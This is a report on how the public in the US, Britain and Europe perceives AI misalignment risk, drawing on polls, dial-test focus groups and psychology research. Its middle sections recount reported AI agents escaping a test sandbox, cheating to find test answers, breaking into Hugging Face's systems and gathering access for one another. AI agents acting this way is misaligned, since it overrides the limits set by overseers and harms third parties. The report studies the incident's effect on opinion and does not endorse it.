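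Even the Doomsday packet produced no clear change in beliefs about losing control, so the experiment never showed that a few pages of any kind could change this belief. That makes the null result for human-like language harder to interpret. Participants had also already formed views of AI from years of news and, in many cases, daily use. Replacing "think" with "mechanisms" in three articles might do little to change those views, though Hou and colleagues say that repeated exposure could still have an effect.

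There was some evidence that people who read the Doomsday packet later described a chatbot in more human-like terms. Fear of AI may therefore lead people to describe it as human-like, instead of or as well as such descriptions causing the fear.

### What films contribute

Science fiction gives people a misalignment story they can picture. In Cheng and colleagues' study, 8% of answers compared AI to a robot, and some mentioned the Terminator, the killer machine from the films. People who have seen those films already have a culprit, a motive and a sequence of events in mind, whereas the argument about the ticket-selling agent takes longer to follow and has no villain.

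The same familiarity gives people a reason to dismiss the story. In the 2023 study by Rethink Priorities, about ten objectors either called the danger science fiction or suggested that films had caused other people's fear. One pointed out that an event isn't likely just because it is a popular theme in fiction. Popularity in fiction isn't evidence against a danger either, since films about plane crashes and epidemics are also popular. The researchers did not sort the answers of people who agreed with the statement, so we don't know how many of them also had films in mind.

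Films may also influence which objections people think of. Two objectors doubted that AI could be a threat without a physical body, and others said it had no feelings. These are good objections to a story about an angry robot, but not to one about software that runs a company's payments and works around attempts to stop it, because such software needs neither a body nor anger. Someone who knows only the film version could reasonably reject it and believe they had ruled out misalignment altogether.

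Exposure to films can't fully explain why people believe an AI could act against its makers. Zombies and hostile aliens have been in films for decades, yet when YouGov gave Americans a list of likely causes of extinction, far fewer chose either of them than chose AI, which people can use on their phones.

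## How real incidents make misalignment believable

People who have seen misalignment only in films know that those examples are invented. In July 2026, news outlets reported a real case in which AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's computer systems. In small focus groups that August, this story made future dangers from AI seem plausible to people who might otherwise have dismissed them. National polls give much weaker evidence that the story changed minds.

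### The availability heuristic

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people judged first place more likely for most of the letters. It is easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K in third place, such as "bike", and people mistook this ease for frequency.

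People may judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. This shortcut often works, because common things tend to be easy to remember. It misleads people when something else makes an example memorable, such as heavy news coverage or a shocking detail. Someone who has just watched footage of a plane crash may overestimate the danger of flying, even though one crash hardly changes the risk.

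How easily people recall examples can matter more than how many they recall. In 1991 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve times they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because the last few were hard to think of. One memorable incident might therefore make misalignment more credible than a long list of laboratory results would.

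Changing one's mind after a real incident can be reasonable, however. Someone who believed that no AI would ever attack a company unasked should revise that belief now that one has. The heuristic misleads people only if they conclude more than the evidence supports, for instance by treating one break-in as a sign that extinction is near. A rise in a poll can't show whether people have revised their beliefs reasonably or gone too far.

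### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what went wrong when the company tested its models' hacking skills. Agents got out of a test environment that should have had no internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI says a main cause was cheating, because the agents were looking for answers to the test.

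Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The known damage was limited. According to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but it had found no evidence of changes to its public models. OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected.

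Most people find the incident less gripping than a cloned voice on the phone or the death of a teenager, because nobody was hurt and the victims were technology companies. But it gave people a dated event that the company responsible had admitted, which arguments about misalignment usually lack.

### The Engagious dial tests

In a dial test, participants listen to a message while turning a dial or moving a slider up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software averages their positions from moment to moment, so researchers can see how people responded to each sentence. Participants usually discuss their reactions afterward.

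Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of US dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm wanted to find a persuasive case for AI safety rules. It planned to begin with problems people already worried about, such as jobs and harm to children, and use the credibility gained to introduce catastrophic risks.

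Round one took place on 28 and 29 July. Its script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as a reason for participants to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For round two, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Dangers that participants in July had treated as conjecture or fearmongering now seemed plausible, and the new script was persuasive to men and women of both ideologies. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

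Participants in round two also brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. People in round one had presumably seen some of the same films, but the films had not made the danger plausible to them. An easily recalled example may therefore do little to make a danger credible if people know it is fiction. Once participants had heard of a real case, they could use the films to picture what might follow. Engagious attributes the film references more simply to the new script, which itself mentioned "science fiction" and "Hollywood".

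Engagious also played participants an optimistic script to counter the safety case, and they disbelieved many of its claims about health, food production and the economy, so they were not simply agreeing with whatever they heard.

Even so, the tests can't show how much of the change came from the incident. Engagious had no control group of comparable people who heard the new script without the incident. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, so listeners may have been more receptive when they reached the incident. Removing the executives could have helped by itself, if conservatives disliked hearing from them.

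The usual limits of focus groups apply as well. Engagious's summary omits the number of participants and all dial scores, so readers can't judge what "sizable" means. The reactions were also immediate. If ease of recall caused them, they might fade within weeks as people forgot the story.

A randomised experiment could separate the two messages. Researchers would write one script in four versions, containing the executives' warnings, the incident, both or neither, and assign each participant to a version by chance. They could then calculate

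effect of the incident = (average belief among those who heard about it) − (average belief among those who did not)

and do the same for the warnings. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

### A misaligned agent or a careless company

Specialists disagree about what the incident is an example of. OpenAI called its models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and the episode a "warning shot". The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in ways its creators did not intend. On this account, training that rewards success can produce a system that "wants" to complete the task in front of it, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain abilities that make it more successful in general.

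In Stokel-Walker's article, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, rejects the word "rogue", arguing that OpenAI gave the agent a task and the agent did it by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word in the narrow sense that the agent's behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, which doesn't mean that it had developed malicious goals.

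The two disagree less than it seems. Both think the agent was trying to pass its test, and neither thinks it was malicious. Passing the test was an intended goal, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen the goal of getting into Hugging Face. The incident is therefore misalignment if the term covers goals an agent adopts along the way. The agent that marks every complaint as resolved is a milder example.

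Other details in OpenAI's account fit neither the idea of AI as a plain tool nor that of a machine rebellion. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might help the others. Some refused to take part, one of them on the grounds that the activity was "clearly unethical".

Other critics care more about who takes the blame than about what the agents were pursuing. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that these two words hide a series of human decisions. By its timeline, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access on 26 May. After an alert in late June, staff advised that the test run did not have to stop. The company fixed part of the problem in early July and resumed testing on 7 July, three days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. Nguyen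 and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were impossible to control. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an inquiry that starts from the model's behaviour could supply the company's defence.

OpenAI concedes much of this, saying that it should have responded sooner to some early signals and that it had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual set-up, it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This supports the critics, because it suggests that ordinary precautions would have made the break-in much less likely. It also supports the misalignment reading, because the models showed this tendency when those precautions were missing.

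Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, suspects the industry's motives because companies that sell AI gain when people believe it is immensely powerful. Higgins thinks many commentators repeated that message instead of asking why OpenAI had restricted its agents so poorly. This is a fair reason to be cautious about OpenAI's wording. But a company doesn't obviously gain by admitting that it lost control of its product, and OpenAI says the response delayed its research at significant cost.

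Outside researchers could check only part of what happened. OpenAI commissioned an analysis from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune (2026), it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Nguyen and colleagues note that METR also did not assess how well the safeguards worked. The public therefore has better evidence of what the agents did that week than of what managers knew in May and June.

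An AI system can be misaligned and its maker negligent at the same time, but the public may respond differently depending on which of the two an account emphasises. A person who hears mainly about ignored alerts could blame corporate carelessness and find a loss of control over AI no more credible than before. Engagious told its participants about a model that escaped, hacked others and engaged in deception, so their reactions don't show how they would have responded to an account that focused on the ignored alerts.

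### American polls before and after the disclosure

Pollsters need to have asked the same question before and after 21 July to show whether the incident changed national opinion. The timing of the later poll also matters, because heads of AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown by mid-September, which could also have changed opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Poll or focus groups |
|---|---|---|
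| 29 May–1 June | | YouGov, US |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models broke into Hugging Face | |
| 25–27 July | | YouGov, US |
| 28–29 July | | Engagious, round one |
| 13 and 20 August | | Engagious, round two |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report | |
| By 16 September | AI company leaders call for a slowdown | |
| 18–21 September | | YouGov, US |
| 30 September | | Quinnipiac publishes its poll |
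| 8 October | | Associated Press reports its poll |

The closest pair of American polls shows no rise in distrust after the disclosure. In *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, Weimer (2026) reports that three-quarters of Americans polled in late May thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions. In a YouGov (2026) poll that began four days after the disclosure, 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions.

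These polls could easily have missed a small effect. The Economist/YouGov (2026) gave a margin of error of 3.5 points for the earlier poll, and the later one had a margin of 3.3. The margin for the difference between them is

√(3.5² + 3.3²) = 4.8 points

Few people may have known about the incident by then, and the national change would be roughly

change in the national figure = share who had heard × average change among those who had heard

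If 30% of Americans had heard about the incident and the figure rose by 10 points among them, it would rise by 3 points nationally, too little for these two polls to detect. The 30% is only an illustration, but most of the Engagious participants still didn't know about the incident in mid-August.

Two months later, in September, the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated another question and found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which it called "little changed" since March. This is a weak test of whether the break-in made misalignment more believable, because a break-in at a technology company doesn't affect most people's daily lives. Someone could come to believe that AI might escape control and still expect it to help with everyday tasks.

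Polls on the pace of AI development allow a rough comparison of opinion before and after the September warnings. In late July, 63% of Americans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a figure of 64% from an October poll by the Associated Press and its research partner NORC. YouGov's figures leave about 11% with no opinion, compared with about 1% in the other poll. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 71% in July and 65% in October. The pollsters' different methods may well explain the difference, but the comparison shows no sign of a surge in concern about AI's pace.

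In *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), YouGov nonetheless described American concern as growing in September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this worry has grown among liberals since 2023 but has hardly changed among conservatives. If the incident had persuaded the country as it persuaded the focus groups, conservatives' concern should have risen too.

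### Britain before and after

British evidence is thinner. YouGov's finding that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could threaten humanity dates from December 2025, seven months before the incident. In September 2026 YouGov reported that Britons were increasingly worried about AI, but its article was prompted by "a series of warnings" that week. Any rise in the figure by then would have reflected the warnings as well as the incident.

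British attitudes to AI had also begun to worsen before July. The Work Foundation, using official survey data from June, reported that UK adults increasingly believed AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and that one in three thought AI could put their job at risk.

An earlier episode shows that belief can rise without a break-in. YouGov found that the share of Britons who listed AI among the most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in the early summer of 2023. No other cause on the list rose. In the meantime, ChatGPT had been released, and leading researchers and executives had signed the CAIS statement on extinction. Yet people were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

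### Why the rise cannot be credited to the incident alone

Concern was already rising in the United States as well. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good grew from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The news site Semafor had reported this result by 29 July, so most or all of the interviews must have taken place before the disclosure. At that rate, concern could have risen about four points between March and September even without the incident. The rise has not been steady, though, since Gallup's figure was 40% in 2023. Worry about jobs grew faster. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

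Several things happened close together after July. Anthropic and Meta said that their own systems had also gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Data centres became an issue in the midterm elections. The executives then issued their warnings, which led directly to many of the polls that attracted attention. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), for example, described its poll as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures".

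The break-in may also have been one reason for the warnings. In August, OpenAI wrote of "pacing capabilities when needed", less than a month before industry leaders called for a slowdown. If the break-in helped persuade those leaders to speak out, it also contributed to the effect of their warnings, and a poll taken in late September can't separate the two influences.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) draws on a survey that might isolate the incident's early effect. The survey ran from 5 July to 1 August and reached 5,154 US adults. If the interviews were spread evenly, about 2,900 people answered before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and 2,200 on or after that date. Comparing the two groups could detect a difference of about three percentage points, or somewhat more after weighting. The researchers would have to check that the groups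 were otherwise alike, since people who answer a survey at once can differ from those who take weeks. The comparison would also cover less than two weeks of news, all of it before OpenAI's full report and the September warnings.

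## How messengers and party loyalty change belief

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%.

Between 18 and 21 September, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. These answers cover AI risks of every kind, so they may reflect general concern more than belief that AI could cause human extinction.

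In October 2025, the Clearer Thinking study found no link between political outlook and overall concern about AI. Travis M. wrote that the issue had not yet been politicized.

### Why the Clearer Thinking study found no divide

The study's size explains only part of the difference. With 403 participants, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.10. Assuming equally sized groups, YouGov's figures for Democrats, independents and Republicans correspond to a correlation of about 0.20, and its figures for liberals and conservatives to about 0.14. The study should easily have detected the first and would probably have detected the second.

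The analysis may have hidden a modest divide, though. For individual concerns, Travis M. listed only correlations above 0.15, so a correlation of 0.14 between ideology and concern about superintelligence would not have appeared. For overall concern, the statistical model included three measures of conservatism together (general, fiscal and social). Most people who score high on one score high on the others, which makes the separate effects hard to estimate and can leave no clear effect for any of them.

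The questions differed too. The study averaged sixteen concerns, including scams and plagiarism, whereas YouGov's trend is about extinction alone.

The date probably also matters, because surveys from 2026 found fairly small party gaps. In February and March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. *Artificial Intelligence*, a topline report from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), found that 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. That survey used a probability sample in June and July, and the gap was within sampling error.

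### Cues from politicians

People with no settled view on a technical subject may adopt the position of a politician they support, or reject the position of one they dislike. On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". His remark can't explain the trend among liberals and conservatives, because YouGov had published that trend by the next day.

Three later polls could have shown an effect. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a survey on 15 and 16 September that asked 1,007 likely voters whether they put safety or innovation first. YouGov asked its question about serious risks next. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the late-September poll by the Associated Press and NORC.

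| Fieldwork in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February–1 March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| 16 June–19 July | AI's effect on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| 15–16 September | Safety comes before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
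| 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The two widest gaps were recorded after the remark, but they also come from different questions. When people are asked whether AI is developing too fast, they may also be judging whether government should slow it down, and the parties may already have disagreed about that. To show that the remark had an effect, a pollster would need answers to the same question, broken down by party, from before and after 14 September.

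Republicans also don't seem to follow Trump automatically on AI. In the poll of 15 and 16 September, 77% of them approved of his performance overall, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. 73% put safety before innovation and 42% thought Trump put innovation first, so at least 15% of Republicans must have seen their own priority as different from his.

Data centres are another AI issue on which many Republicans were evidently willing to disagree with their party's leader. The Trump administration favoured building more AI infrastructure, yet the share of Republicans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 39% to 54% between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), even the strongest supporters of Trump's political movement were more likely to oppose a local data centre (42%) than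 to support one (25%). However, people can oppose a nearby data centre without believing that AI is dangerous.

The best evidence for a cue comes from Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Among Republicans, AI's net favourability (the share who view it favourably minus the share who view it unfavourably) was +17 in December 2025. It fell to −1 in September, then recovered to +15 in early October after Trump held a summit with technology executives and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves.

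But opinion also improved among other Americans. Net favourability nationwide rose by 10 points between September and October, from −9 to +1. If Republicans made up 40% of the sample, their 16-point rise would account for about 6 of those 10 points, and everyone else would have to have risen by about 6 points to account for the rest. Trump's praise of AI seems unlikely to have won over Democrats, and 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the order he signed to rename AI "Super Intelligence".

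Party cues may be weak so far because voters don't strongly associate AI with either party. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle it. Polls also differ on which party leads. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Navigator Research found Democrats nine points ahead in October.

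### Trust in companies and in government

Liberals may have become more worried because they lost trust in the companies that build AI. In the Harris Poll's annual ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. The timing fits YouGov's trend, but fear of AI could equally have damaged the companies' reputations.

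Trust in government also differs by party. The Washington Times (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 44% of all adults. In YouGov's survey of February and March, 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. The gap was wider for the military, which 77% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats trusted to do so. Someone who expects the authorities to act competently has a reason to find stories of both government misuse and loss of control less credible.

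This explanation has an obvious difficulty. If conservatives found a Republican government reassuring, their worry about extinction should have fallen after 2024, but it stayed level. It could have stayed level if two changes cancelled out. The average change across the two groups was a rise of 9 points, so a general rise of that size, plus a party effect of 10 points in opposite directions, would produce the pattern YouGov found:

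liberals: 9 + 10 = +19 points

conservatives: 9 − 10 = −1 point

Party cues or trust in companies could explain the figures equally well. A change of party in the White House would help to separate the two explanations, because trust in government should then rise among Democrats relative to Republicans, while attitudes to the companies might not change.

### Cultural cognition

The law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues developed the theory of cultural cognition, which says that people tend to believe in risks that fit their group's values and dismiss risks that conflict with those values. For example, someone who strongly supports free enterprise may be reluctant to believe in a danger whose obvious remedy is regulation, while someone who distrusts big business may believe in it readily.

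In a 2009 experiment by Kahan's group on nanotechnology, which few Americans knew much about, participants who received no information judged its risks in much the same way whatever their values. Among those who read balanced information, people with different values disagreed more. Similarly, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction by AI in 2023, then diverged as the subject became familiar.

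The Clearer Thinking study could test this more directly than it has so far. Its longer descriptions barely changed average concern, but they could have made progressives more worried and conservatives less worried, with the two effects cancelling out. Travis M. suggests that values may drive concern about AI as much as facts do, because extra information had no larger effect than spirituality or political outlook.

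The influence of values is clearer in particular stories. Travis M. thinks the conservatives who worried less about inequality and discrimination were applying their general attitudes on those subjects to AI. YouGov found the same pattern in a survey on technology in general, where 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans were concerned about its effect on economic inequality, and the shares were the same for discrimination. But more Republicans than Democrats were concerned about its effect on moral values (75% compared with 63%), so conservatives don't simply worry less about technology.

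### Which stories divide the parties

The Annenberg surveys covered AI's likely effect on thirteen areas of life. The table shows eight of them and groups people who lean towards a party with its supporters.

| Area | Democrats expecting a negative effect | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| The economy | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | 12 |
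| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| US competition with China | 47% | 40% | 7 |
| Mental health | 52% | 46% | 6 |

Democrats were more pessimistic in all thirteen areas, by an average of 11 points, so much of the gap on any one story may come from general concern about AI rather than from that story. Each gap has a margin of error of about seven points, and only the gap on the environment is clearly larger than the average.

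Majorities of both parties expect AI to harm children's safety, and the gap between them is relatively small. Half of Republicans expected AI to harm employment, so the parties share this fear too, but the gap was still one of the larger ones. Democrats were also more worried about their own jobs or hours (35% against 21%). The parties agree more about what government should do. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted it to give high priority to protecting workers, and similar shares wanted it to keep AI under human control.

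Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries like China a high priority, but slightly less likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on that competition. Someone who considers a Chinese lead in AI the greatest danger may reject a slowdown for that reason. But Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she couldn't accept "they're doing it, so we have to do it" as a reason.

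Party averages also hide people who accept one story and reject another. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the same reporters that AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but said its speed "doesn't really bother me".

### Two readings of executives' warnings

The heads of AI companies are unusual messengers because they warn about a product they sell. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in these executives, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. The question was about trust in general, so the results don't show how many people disbelieve the warnings.

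One way to read a warning is as an admission against interest, a statement that could hurt the speaker. If a cigarette manufacturer says that smoking kills, even people who distrust the company have reason to listen. An AI executive who calls for a slowdown invites regulation and could lose sales, so on this reading the executive must be sincerely worried.

The other way to read the warning is as advertising. A system that could end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors may want to own part of it. Executives might also welcome strict rules if their smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply. On this reading, the warning is evidence of what helps the company but provides little evidence about the danger.

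*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. If more than half believed the warnings and 74% had little or no trust in the executives, at least about a quarter of Americans must believe the warnings while distrusting the executives. These people can't be believing the warnings because they trust the executives. They may see the warnings as admissions, or they may have feared AI already.

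There is less evidence about who holds the advertising reading. Higgins, who criticized the industry's account of the Hugging Face incident, holds it explicitly. The conservatives in Engagious' focus groups may have held it too, since they found the executives' warnings less convincing than liberals did, but they could have had other reasons for doubt.

Distrust of AI companies can also make failure stories about misalignment more believable. Someone who thinks AI executives are reckless has reason to discount their warnings, but also to expect them to lose control of their systems.

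Most people know too little about these executives to have an opinion of them. Navigator Research found that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83% with Dario Amodei. Altman was viewed unfavourably by 22% and favourably by 13%, and Amodei by 12% and 6%. Elon Musk is much better known and much more partisan. His net favourability is −20 among all Americans but +31 among Republicans.

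A messenger's apparent values can matter as much as their expertise. In a 2010 experiment by Kahan's group, participants read arguments about a vaccine from fictional experts whose political values they could guess. Participants disagreed with each other most when each expert took the side expected of someone with those values, and less when the experts took unexpected sides. Republicans might therefore take a warning about AI more seriously from Musk or a conservative politician than from a liberal academic, though vaccines are a different subject and Musk also sells AI.

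### Gender, age, income and religion

In the Clearer Thinking study, twelve personal traits, including age, gender, income, education and politics, together explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern about AI.

Women in that study were more concerned than men by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The gap was clearest for autonomous weapons and inequality, where concern had a correlation of 0.17 with gender. Navigator Research's results for older men are consistent with this. In October 2026, men aged 55 and over had a net favourability towards AI of +12, compared with +1 for all adults.

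Differences in use may explain some of the gender gap. In 2025, YouGov found that 31% of American men and 20% of women had used AI to draft or proofread text, and 19% of men and 7% of women had used it for coding. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. However, some people may avoid AI because they already dislike it.

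Younger adults expect more harm from AI than older adults in several surveys. In the Annenberg survey from February and March, 53% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. In June and July, the figures were 47% and 30%. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. Ortutay and Sanders also report more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older.

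But the age gap depends on the question. In Pew's June 2026 survey, adults aged 65 and over were slightly more likely than those under 30 to be more concerned than excited about AI. The Clearer Thinking study found no effect of age on overall concern. In the Annenberg data, adults under 30 were more pessimistic than those 65 and over by 32 points on the environment, 19 on jobs and 9 on children's safety online.

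Household income had no detectable effect on overall concern in the Clearer Thinking study, which fits the ABC News poll's result on inequality.

In the Clearer Thinking study, participants who were more religious tended to be more concerned about relationships with AIs (a correlation of 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation) and about AI suffering (0.16). Spirituality had a slightly wider influence than religion and was the only trait besides gender with a clear effect on overall concern. This is a single study of 403 people, and Travis M. is reluctant to guess what "spiritual" meant to those who chose it.

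## How the ranking differs between countries

Countries can differ in how much they worry about AI overall and in which failure stories worry them most. Differences in overall worry are large and well documented, while the ranking of stories seems to vary less, though there is little good evidence on the ranking outside North America, Europe and Australia. The two are easy to confuse because people in a country with high general concern will report more worry than people elsewhere about almost any single story a pollster asks about.

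### English-speaking countries and continental Europe

YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports an August 2025 survey of nine countries. The table gives the lowest and highest national figures in each group.

| Answer | Australia, Britain, Canada, US | Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits will outweigh its drawbacks | 25–28% | 31–49% |
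| Its drawbacks will outweigh its benefits | 31–36% | 14–27% |
| Worried about AI's effect on their future career | 33–36% | 21–28% |
| The same, among people aged 18–29 | 40–49% | 23–38% |

The two groups of countries don't overlap in any row of the table, but they do on the view that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. That was the most common view in all nine countries, held by between 45% and 66%, with Britain and Australia highest.

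Countries disagree much more about what AI has already done to jobs than about what it will do. YouGov's net scores for AI's effect on job security (positive answers minus negative ones) were −56 in Britain, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain, a spread of 66 points. Net scores for the forecast (the share expecting more jobs minus the share expecting fewer) have a spread of at most 29 points. Many Spaniards therefore expect AI to destroy jobs but don't think it has started to.

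Harm to news is a more widely shared worry. *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI, Big Tech* (English, Posthofen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in eight of the nine countries, between 42% and 57% of people thought AI had been bad for news and the media. Extinction by AI ranked low everywhere. When YouGov asked people to pick three items from a list, an average of 13% chose AI, one percentage point below the share who chose bees dying out.

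The countries divide less neatly by language on some questions. When YouGov asked about AI's effect on society in late 2025, Britain and the United States both had a net score of −23, but France (−13) was more negative than Australia (−10) or Canada (−2). Spain (+20) and Romania (+17) were the most positive.

A separate survey by the polling company Mandate found a similar gap. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of people in seven continental European countries. But in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral or didn't know whether AI was good or bad, so part of the gap comes from Europeans who haven't made up their minds.

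### Relationships and jobs in Seismic's survey

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to press for action on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

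With about 10,000 respondents, a gap of three points is probably not chance. But it is an average over five countries, and the order could differ in any one of them. If each country counts equally, relationships could lead by six points in four countries and trail by nine in the fifth:

(4 × 6 − 9) ÷ 5 = 3

Of the parents surveyed, 52% were worried about their children becoming friends with an AI and 69% about a romantic relationship with one. The survey took place before the Raine lawsuit, so publicity about that case can't explain these figures.

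People in the five countries ranked AI low among national problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues think the public sees AI as part of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure. This could explain why few people call AI a leading problem even though a majority worry about its effect on jobs, since some of them may think of that worry as being about unemployment.

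Seismic also divided respondents into groups by outlook instead of nationality. Each person placed themselves on fifteen sliders between pairs of opposing statements. The analysts combined answers that tended to go together into a few broad dimensions, then fitted a model that treats the public as a mixture of overlapping clusters. To decide how many clusters to use, they calculated

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

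where L measures how well the model fits the answers, k is the number of quantities it has to estimate, and n is the number of respondents. A lower score is better, so extra clusters have to improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The analysts settled on twenty, and picked out five whose members were unusually worried about some aspect of AI, or saw their jobs as exposed to it, and were also more likely to take civic action.

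Trippenbach and colleagues describe two of the five groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily and trust it more than most people do, but fear for their own jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. "World Guardians" are older, better off and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about AI's effects on society, including AI decisions in warfare (57%) and politics (54%).

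Seismic estimates that the two groups contain 20.2 million and 31.2 million people, or very roughly 4% and 7% of adults in the five countries. They show that people can become concerned about AI for opposite reasons, either because of their own prospects or because of everyone else's. Seismic chose these groups because they are unusual, so their views can't be taken as those of a typical German or Pole. This kind of model can also split opinions that vary smoothly into separate clusters, so the twenty clusters may not be twenty distinct communities.

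### What Britons and Australians fear most

In June 2026 the ONS (2026) asked 3,510 people in Great Britain how AI could negatively affect their lives and let them choose as many answers as they liked. The most common answers were that AI makes fake news hard to spot (81%), that it could use their personal data without permission (77%) and that it makes them more likely to fall victim to cybercrime (63%). Only about a third chose losing a job.

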